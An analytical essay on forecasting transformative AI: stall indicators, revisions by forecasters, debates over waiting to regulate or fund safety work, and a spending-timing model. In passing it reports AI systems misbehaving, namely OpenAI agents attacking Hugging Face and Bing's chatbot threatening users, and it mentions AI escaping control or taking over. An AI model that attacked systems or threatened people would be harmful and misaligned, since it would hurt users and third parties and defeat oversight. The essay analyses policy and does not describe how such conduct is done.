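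Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap. He extrapolated the longer horizons from the ECI instead of measuring them, and 80% horizons are the less reliable kind. Some real requests may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of them, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold the internal figure down. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold gap, and the tests by METR and Epoch AI also suggest a gap.

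AI could therefore stall in the abilities that matter most while both famous charts kept rising. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes this in its slow scenario, where reasoning models keep improving on self-contained problems with clear answers, but those problems make up only part of most jobs. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

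### Indicators and how long they take

A real slowdown would take months to show. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months to seven, horizons would take about nine months to fall below the old trend by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's confidence interval extended below its central estimate by the same factor. If the ECI's growth halved from 14 points a year to 7, it would take almost nine months to fall five points behind the old trend, which is the size of the latest step between record holders. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that some measurements come well after a model's release and that METR skips some releases.

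Compute and revenue can give earlier warning, but neither measures capability. Progress at Anthropic sped up even though, as Davidson notes, compute growth had not. Revenue can keep rising after capability stalls, because many customers have yet to adopt existing models. In the table, the times needed to see a change are rough estimates.

| Indicator | Reading that favours a stall | Reading that counts against one | Late 2026 | Time to show a real change |
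|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons on checkable tasks | Several new models fit a doubling time of seven months or more | New models keep to a doubling time of about four months or less | About 3.6 months, though the fitted line could hide a recent bend | About 9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The best score rises less than 7 points a year, with room left on the tests | The best score rises 14 points a year or more | A record of 174, above the earlier trend | About 9 months |
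| Open-ended work | New models do better on checkable tests but no better when experts judge their work | Experts start using models' research plans and evaluations | Some improvement, but METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, and no model met Epoch AI's employee standard | A year or more, because there are few repeated tests |
| Time saved on a fixed research task | People with a newer model take as long as people with the old one | Each new model saves substantial time | 4.4 hours instead of 8, in one pilot | One or two model generations |
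| Returns on new training runs | At several companies, models with far more training compute barely beat their predecessors | Gains match or exceed what scaling laws predict | No strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, in Mowshowitz's summary of METR's assessment, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence | 1–2 years, since the next much larger pretraining runs may not come before 2027 |
| Compute growth | Frontier training compute grows 2.5× a year or less, and better algorithms don't make up the difference | Growth stays near 5× a year, or capability keeps rising without it | About 5× a year since 2020 | About a year, with earlier warning from data-centre construction |
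| Revenue | Growth collapses while prices and chip supply hold steady | Customers keep spending more as new models arrive | OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in the year to August, and Anthropic's grew faster | 2–3 quarters, but it may lag behind capability |

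## What a possible stall does to the forecast

Most of the limits on compute start to matter around 2028, so a stall would change the odds of transformative AI in the 2030s much more than the odds for 2027. This counts against the view, held by people who accept premise 3, that a possible stall makes the date too uncertain to plan around.

### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

Benjamin Todd argues that we will probably either get artificial general intelligence (AGI) by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly. He defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. He makes this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he updated in October 2026.

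Todd doubts that AGI is about as likely to arrive in the next five years as in the five after them, because AI progress depends on compute and research, and both are growing at rates that can't last. The compute available for training and running AI is tripling every year, and OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Todd expects shortages of chips and power to slow the growth of compute after 2028. Growth in the number of researchers would probably slow in the early 2030s, unless AI could do their work by then. If both slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

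Suppose AGI needs more compute than developers have today, and the amount is equally likely to fall anywhere within the next six tenfold increases. While compute triples each year, it covers almost half of a tenfold increase annually, so each year has about an 8% chance of being the year AGI arrives. If compute grew only 50% a year, which Todd considers possible from 2029, each year would cover less than a fifth of a tenfold increase, and the chance would fall to about 3%. The forecast would then peak before the slowdown and have a long tail after it.

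The peak also depends on AGI being within reach by about 2030, which Todd supports by extending current trends. Frontier AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has been more than tripling each year. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, which he thinks would require systems close to AGI. In September 2026, models could do, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people three hours. On the trend since 2024, they would manage month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later.

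Todd gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. He gives 30% to a medium one, in which progress starts to slow but transformative AI still arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% includes a long scenario, in which AI becomes excellent at clearly defined tasks but can't do the long, ill-defined work that most jobs involve. He says these figures could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

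The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the yearly chance of AGI follows the growth of compute and research. Todd mentions that AGI may need a conceptual breakthrough, or that AI may have to spend years gathering experience in real workplaces. In either case, the chance would depend on calendar time as well as compute, so it would peak lower and fall less steeply after 2030.

### An invented example

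The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose transformative AI has a 12% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it doesn't, a 12% chance of arriving in 2028. From 2029 the yearly chance is 20% if AI hasn't stalled and 2% if it has. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2035 without a stall is then

$$1-0.88^2\times 0.8^7\approx 84\%$$

If scaling stalls, 0.98 replaces 0.8 and the result is 33%. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance of a stall.

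| | No stall | Stall from 2029 | Even odds of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 50% | 26% | 38% |
| Chance by the end of 2035 | 84% | 33% | 58% |
| Median year | 2030 | 2050 | 2033 |

The stall moves the median from 2030 to 2050 and leaves the risk before 2029 unchanged. Someone who can't tell which median is right still knows there is a 23% chance that transformative AI arrives within about two years.

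A single year is a poor summary of the forecast for someone with even odds. Their median is 2033, which isn't close to either of the other two medians, and they also have to allow a 25% chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2050.

The early risk stays the same only because the example rules out a stall before 2029. If investors cut funding during 2027 and the yearly chance fell to 2% from 2028, the chance by the end of 2028 would drop from 23% to 14%, which is still a large risk.

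A possible stall matters less to the forecast if transformative AI is more likely to arrive early. If its chance of arriving were 35% in each of the first two years, it would have a 58% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The median arrival year would then be 2028 whether or not AI stalled afterwards.

### Two real forecasts

Published forecasts have a similar shape. Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be able to match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

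Ord also divided this forecast by American presidential terms. Kokotajlo's figures imply a 28% chance during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would cover about a third of the probability.

Ord's forecast is broader, and its median of 2038 is eight years later. He gave the same median in an interview in July 2026, and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. The two medians differ partly because they are for different events. Ord's transformative AI has to double the rate of progress and also be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with ours). AI could match top experts some time before it reached that threshold.

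### The AI Futures Project's revisions

According to premise 5, forecasts like these will get firmer if people wait. The best public test of this is the record of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, because the group regularly publishes and explains its revisions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario.

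The forecasts lengthened again when the AI Futures Project published a rebuilt model at the end of December 2025. The group was now forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Much of the change came from the new model and a lower estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research in early 2025. Recent events also supported longer forecasts. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt had observed that companies had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4 without producing a very large jump.

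By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, so they were still about two years apart. New models had kept to the faster trend in METR's time horizons, and both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

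In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident. They had added two forecasting methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the part above 1×) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, reaching that level in the spring of 2028. He found it striking that this method, the revenue method and the older one based on time horizons all gave basically the same answer.

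Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The agreement that had reassured Kokotajlo in August evidently hadn't prevented a large error in the model.

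The November update reports a unanimous forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

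The group reached these dates in several ways. If progress continues at its recent pace, without speeding up further, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from the speed-ups that staff reported gave a date of mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7× estimate, the median was February 2027. But several of these methods use data from Anthropic or METR's assessment of it, so the results are not independent. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were only 1.3×, in which case the group will probably have to lengthen its forecasts again.

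Each of these revisions had a sensible reason, but they did not get smaller as evidence accumulated. The largest revision of 2026 came last, just after the authors had said they felt more confident. For this group at least, waiting a year and a half after *AI 2027* changed the forecast without making it much more dependable.

### Is everyone moving, or one group?

Like the AI Futures Project, Davidson revised his forecast, shortening his timelines after METR's report. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who had long argued that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Ord had reported Patel's earlier median as 2032, for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human does. Superintelligence is normally a higher bar, so Patel's timeline has probably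 shortened by more than two years.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an even shorter forecast. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. The next day, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that transformative events might be months rather than years away (Häggström 2026, *Timelines are getting crazy short*).

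These changes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent changes would be. Most came within three weeks of METR's report, and some forecasters also influenced one another. Häggström, for example, had begun shortening his timelines the week before, but said Christiano's interview added to the change. If METR overestimated the speed-up, many of the new forecasts share its error.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly. He points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, whereas many people with long timelines doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is better than experts at everything. They think that step needs data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence against this view.

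Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's staff as much as they report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep frontier models. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3×. But OpenAI asked them to compare frontier models with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the 1.3× leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The gap between the two companies is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

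In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also thinks many of the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

Other evidence also suggests that forecasters had been reacting too slowly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI companies' leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd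 says he was too slow too. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had already reached the top of the benchmark by September 2026.

If forecasts keep moving in a predictable direction, forecasters should allow for that now. But the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 before moving earlier in 2026, so the next surprise need not move them earlier again.

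Ord found that the forecasts of Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher with much longer timelines, moved closer together between 2023 and March 2026, as Kokotajlo's dates got later and Erdil's got earlier. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was then 2045, 15 years after Kokotajlo's for expert-level AI. When they met on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median for full automation was 2040 and Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Both had moved to earlier dates, so the gap was still about 13 years, though the thresholds aren't identical.

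They are much closer on the near future. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI research will set off an explosion in capability within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both agreed that this was not a huge difference and that even a 10–20% chance warrants a serious plan. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems can keep speeding up AI research when compute is fixed, which is also the main uncertainty about whether slower scaling would lead to a stall. As in the invented example, two forecasters who disagree about this can have medians more than a decade apart even when both see a substantial risk in the next few years.

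### Years of notice, or months

If the AI Futures Project is right, there will be little warning. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July 2027. The group would have first called this likely only eight months earlier, even though its members follow the evidence more closely than almost anyone. Other informed people would still have disagreed, and the group was far from certain about the broader milestone. A government that waited for experts to agree before acting might see agreement only weeks ahead, or not at all.

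A stall would give people more time, but they would take a while to recognise it. Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index would take about nine months to show that the pace of progress had halved, and a slowdown in open-ended work would take longer to detect. Forecasters would then have to judge whether a new method or AI-run research was about to restore the old pace. Todd expects the question to be settled between about 2028 and 2032. Even then, people would know only that transformative AI was probably not imminent, and it could still arrive at any time in the following decades.

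In the invented example, someone who gives a stall a 50% chance and waits until the end of 2030 has a 38% chance that transformative AI arrives first. If it hasn't arrived by then, its absence alone raises the probability of a stall only from 50% to 60%. Measurements of progress could raise it much further, but they would come too late in the 38% of cases where transformative AI had already arrived.

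## Reasons to wait, and the replies

People who argue for waiting usually want to delay particular things, such as research on systems nobody has built yet or a law that would be hard to repeal. Hardly anyone argues that the whole field should wait. Some of their reasons would hold even if forecasts about scaling never became more certain.

### Work on the wrong systems

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) explains why early safety work may be worth much less than later work. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help against it, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. In his example, someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might then learn that another risk mattered more, that she had studied the wrong part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she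 should have worked on policy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

A stall would make this problem worse. If scaling stops working and developers take ten years to find a replacement, today's work on interpreting and testing language models might be of little use for the new systems. Some people in the field therefore expect the technical needs to become reasonably clear only about three years before transformative AI. They would like AI development to slow down so that this period lasts longer, and in the meantime they favour work on strategy and on better tools for reasoning.

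Nobody will know when those last three years begin, which makes them hard to rely on. Under Ord's March 2026 forecast, there was a 10% chance that they had already begun. Under Kokotajlo's, which was for AI that matches top experts, the chance was more than 27%.

Ord didn't conclude that people should wait, because he thought four effects make some work more valuable when it comes early:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is training the wrong kind of specialists, it wastes less by finding out sooner.
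- **Self-improvement.** Someone who takes a degree at the start of a career has more years in which to use it, and an organisation gains in the same way from fixing its management early.
- **Growth.** Some work produces more workers or more money later. Ord thought an hour spent on building a movement early on could well lead to a hundred extra hours of work.
- **Serial depth.** Some projects have stages that must follow one another, as when builders have to finish one storey before they start the next. Ord was least sure about this effect, since the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most.

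He also thought some early research on specific risks was worthwhile, because it could show whether a risk was credible, make the subject academically respectable, and give donors and recruits something concrete to support.

Ord's advice depended on having a lot of time. In the survey he cited, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. With less time, nearsightedness matters less, because the dangerous systems are more likely to resemble today's. But growth also has less time to compound. A movement that grows 20% a year becomes about 115 times larger over the 26 years from 2014 to 2040, 9 times larger over the 12 years to Ord's present median of 2038, and only 1.7 times larger over three years. Short timelines therefore weaken both the case for waiting and the case for building a movement first.

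### Rules that outlast their assumptions

A researcher can drop the wrong topic within months, whereas a bad law may stay in force for decades. Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, gives this as his reason for caution in *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025). He had opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable models, even though he suspected that models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks. He wasn't confident enough about when the threat would come or what it would look like.

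SB 1047 would have written thresholds based on training compute into law. Ball thinks these thresholds were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill, because OpenAI had by then released o1, which relied on inference scaling. Bengio and colleagues agree that inference scaling may undermine such thresholds. They add that major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

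Ball's conduct is a good example of how to wait. He said publicly that he would change his position if models learned to reflect on their work, catch mistakes and backtrack. When o1 appeared, he took a few weeks to decide that it met this condition, and a year later he supported SB 53, the successor to the bill he had opposed. He also wants governments to adopt "no regrets" policies now, before transformative AI is certain. These are measures that would be useful whatever form transformative AI takes and whenever it comes.

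Even this kind of waiting has drawbacks. One reader of Ball's essay replied that inaction during a critical period also locks people into a path. Ball himself expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist, so by the time policymakers know which measures are wise, they may no longer be able to pass them.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early and waiting too long both carry risks. The previous edition of their report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned more strongly that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities suddenly leapt ahead. Bengio and colleagues don't say which mistake is worse, because they make no policy recommendations.

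The answer may depend on the type of rule. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is the first type and requiring a nutrition label is the second. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they consider it a reason to introduce reporting and disclosure rules, which cost less and produce the missing evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also responds to the dilemma with similar measures.

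Casper and colleagues distrust the demand for more evidence partly because tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used it for years to hold off regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that people who ask for evidence about AI are wrong. A better argument is that evidence doesn't build up by itself, because AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. More recently, Anthropic redacted most of the information about the speed of its research that METR had found most informative.

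A clean safety record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth ended in disaster. If the worst harms from AI come from capabilities that no system has yet, a government could collect years of reassuring evidence before any of those harms occurred.

### If AI is an ordinary technology

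Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument against drastic action in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station opened to clearly raise productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, however fast the technology improves.

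If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, policies designed to contain a superintelligence could do lasting harm. Their main example is nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. This would concentrate the market in a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect every service that relied on it. Making powerful AI widely available would avoid that problem but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They think a compromise is unlikely to work, because some measures that help in one of these futures do damage in the other.

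They don't defend waiting in general. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and to build resilience, society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Many of the measures they propose, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They also want policymakers to be ready to change course.

In 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. Writing again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they defined an intervention as extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features it has, they argued, the stronger the justification should be. But they warned that policymakers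 who fail to invest in resilience will have to resort to extraordinary measures later. So even on their view, delay makes the drastic measures they oppose more likely.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, move further from the case for waiting. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. But they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will, and they see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

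Critics of the 2025 essay mostly attack its comparison with electricity. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), earlier inventions helped people to think, whereas AI can do the thinking itself, so their history may be a poor guide to AI. Slow adoption would then be evidence mainly about institutions rather than AI. The critique adds that preventing an unlikely catastrophe can still deserve high priority if the catastrophe would be bad enough. But it grants that the essay's conclusions about resilience could still hold even if AI isn't a normal technology.

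Misuse is a more serious problem for the argument from slow adoption. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but someone who wants to make a pathogen doesn't have to reorganise anything. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in their reply to Thompson. Their case against drastic measures therefore depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. That depends on investment, which Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have been slow to make.

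Their 2025 prediction about AI forecasting is also in doubt. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, but the 2026 critique said this was already proving false. Ben Wilson reported in "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026) that the ten best forecasting bots had statistically tied with ten professionals, who had been 20 points ahead in spring 2025. A tie does not yet prove the prediction wrong, but it would fail if the bots improved much further.

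Whether waiting helps also depends on the kind of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already fixed, so more measurements settled the question. Nobody can settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way, because it depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of AI escaping human control is like the asteroid, since research can test the assumptions behind it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares this risk to nuclear war, because it depends on billions of choices about how to use AI and on what attackers do.

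The date of transformative AI seems to involve both uncertainty that research can reduce and uncertainty that it can't. Experiments could reveal whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI systems doing AI research, but not whether investors will panic in 2028 or governments will order a slowdown. Waiting for research could therefore narrow the forecast somewhat, but much of the spread would remain.

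### False alarms

If people who work on AI risk warn of a crisis in a particular year and it doesn't come, others may stop listening to them. In his Forethought essay, Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027. Many people heard of the *AI 2027* scenario through media reports that presented it as a sharp prediction, although it was meant as an illustration. He fears that if transformative AI comes much later, the people trying to prevent a catastrophe may have lost much of their influence by then.

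A good forecaster can easily look wrong. If Kokotajlo had given only the most likely year from his early-2026 forecast, 2028, he would have had a 73% chance of looking wrong by his own estimate. Ord thinks most listeners treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Ord suggests giving a range instead. An official who heard Kokotajlo's whole forecast would learn that such AI could arrive within a year or six presidential terms later, and might reasonably sum this up as having no idea when it will come. Ord thinks that summary leaves out some information but is much less misleading than "four years".

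A range of dates is harder to discredit, but for that reason it can sound like an excuse. Forecasters can make it more useful by saying in advance what they expect to see along the way and what would change their minds, as Ball did with reasoning models. Listeners then have something to check long before the last date in the range.

Even a careful forecast can look like a false alarm if people act on it and prevent what it predicted. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If developers slow down because of the warning, 2027 will pass without one, and many people will forget that the forecast was conditional.

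The danger of false alarms is a weak reason to delay safety work, because a company can secure its models against theft, and a government can train people to test them, without announcing when transformative AI will arrive. It is a better reason for restraint in public campaigns, especially those that ask for large sacrifices because the crisis is supposedly a year away.

### Waiting for events to decide

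Ord objects to waiting more generally because he thinks the uncertainty probably won't be resolved before transformative AI arrives. By then, he argues, there will be time only for "knee-jerk" responses, so waiting until then in effect means choosing "one of the bluntest and least effective options available".

The forecasts of 2026 mostly support his view of the uncertainty, since they shifted a lot without converging on a date. New evidence also persuaded some audiences much more than others. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) was suspicious of METR's report on Anthropic, citing the redactions, METR's close ties to the industry it monitors, and Anthropic's plan to sell shares that week at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A government that waits for everyone to accept the evidence may therefore never act.

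But a government may not need a date to act. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are still about 13 years apart, yet they agree that even Erdil's lower odds of an explosion in AI capability within three years warrant a serious plan. If those odds are enough to justify a measure, a government has no reason to delay it while the two disagree about the 2030s.

The official responses of 2026 also fit Ord's description fairly well. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, report that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model. It had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) reports that on 12 June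 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw the two models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The order had features of all three kinds that Narayanan and Kapoor list. It was precautionary, it restricted a developer rather than an attacker, and the executive branch imposed it without a new law.

Later responses also followed events. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The White House had by then announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it. Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that in September an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety fears and dozens of politicians around the world called for new rules.

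These episodes are also evidence against the bleakest reading of Ord's objection. They all came before transformative AI, so governments got some warning while they still had time to use it. The order to Anthropic was blunt, but it took effect quickly and lasted less than three weeks. If more incidents like these precede transformative AI, people who wait may get several chances to act.

How well they use those chances depends on what they have prepared. The government asked for time to assess GPT-5.6. Such an assessment requires secure access to the model, staff who know how to test it, and some idea of which results should delay its release. A government that had put off these preparations until the forecast became firmer could only have blocked the model or allowed its release without testing.

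## How much a firmer forecast is worth

Someone who postpones a choice gives up time in return for a better-informed decision. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision can be expected to turn out if the decision-maker first learns the answer to a question. A free, immediate answer can't do any harm, because the decision-maker can ignore it. But a forecast for transformative AI firms up slowly, and the plans that depend on it need time to work.

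### An invented choice

Suppose a funder can start a short-term plan, start a long-term plan, or wait until it is clear whether scaling has stalled and then choose. The numbers in the table are invented and stand for how much good each option does.

| | Transformative AI comes soon | AI stalls first |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term plan now | 10 | 3 |
| Long-term plan now | 2 | 12 |
| Wait, then choose | 4 | 11 |

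A funder who waits always picks the right plan but starts it late. That costs 6 points if transformative AI comes soon, because little time is left, and only 1 point after a stall. If $p$ is the chance that it comes soon, the expected results are

$$\text{short}=3+7p,\qquad \text{long}=12-10p,\qquad \text{wait}=11-7p$$

Waiting is the best choice when $p$ is between 1/3 and 4/7. The funder does better to start the long-term plan now if $p$ is below that range, or the short-term plan now if $p$ is above it.

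At even odds, the short-term plan is worth 6.5, the long-term plan 7 and waiting 7.5. With a free and immediate answer, the funder would get 10 half the time and 12 the other half. That averages 11, which is 4 points more than choosing the long-term plan now. Waiting gains only half a point over that plan because the delay reduces the gain by the other 3.5.

If the answer comes later still, waiting might be worth only 1 when transformative AI comes soon. The long-term plan then does better than waiting in both cases (2 against 1, and 12 against 11), so waiting is never best, whatever the odds. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is never best if it is worth less than about 2.9 in the "soon" case.

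The answer may also be wrong. Suppose a funder who waits and then picks the wrong plan gets 1 if transformative AI comes soon and 3 after a stall. If the two outcomes are equally likely, waiting is worthwhile only if the answer is right at least 91% of the time. Few of the measurements that might reveal a stall are that reliable, and most take nine months or more to show a change.

The case for delay therefore depends more on how much the funder can still do once the forecast becomes firmer than on how uncertain the date is.

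### How fast to spend

Funders don't have to commit everything to one plan. They can spend some of their money this year and invest the rest, and Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast they should spend it. Their model has one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder has three stocks, which are money ($M$), safety research ($R$) and influence over AI developers ($I$):

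$$\frac{dM}{dt}=rM-x_R-x_I$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=x_R^{\eta_R}R^{\alpha_R}+\lambda_R R,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=x_I^{\eta_I}I^{\alpha_I}c(t)+\lambda_I I$$

Money grows at rate $r$ and falls with spending on research ($x_R$) and influence ($x_I$). The exponents $\eta$ set how quickly returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending produces 23% more new research, and 0.2 for influence, where doubling it produces 15% more. The $\alpha$ terms let existing work make further work cheaper or more expensive. $\lambda$ is negative because research and influence both lose value over time, research by about 3% a year and influence by half in less than three years. The term $c(t)$ raises the price of influence as more groups compete for it, until a dollar buys a fiftieth of what it bought in 2015.

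Research and influence combine into preparedness ($S$), which determines the chance of success ($Q$) if AGI arrives at that moment:

$$S=\big(\gamma R^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)I^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},\qquad Q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the relative importance of research, and $\rho$ sets how well research and influence can replace each other. $Q$ follows an S-shaped curve, with $l$ setting its steepness and $S_0$ its midpoint. Extra preparation does little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

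$$U=\int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability that AGI arrives at time $t$. The discount rate $d$, set at 2% a year, covers other disasters that would make the work useless.

The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of capital. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule does than spending 4% every year. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

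| Difficulty of success | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% (+38%) | About 18% (+18%) | About 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | About 30% (+39%) | About 12% (+15%) | About 10% (+12%) |
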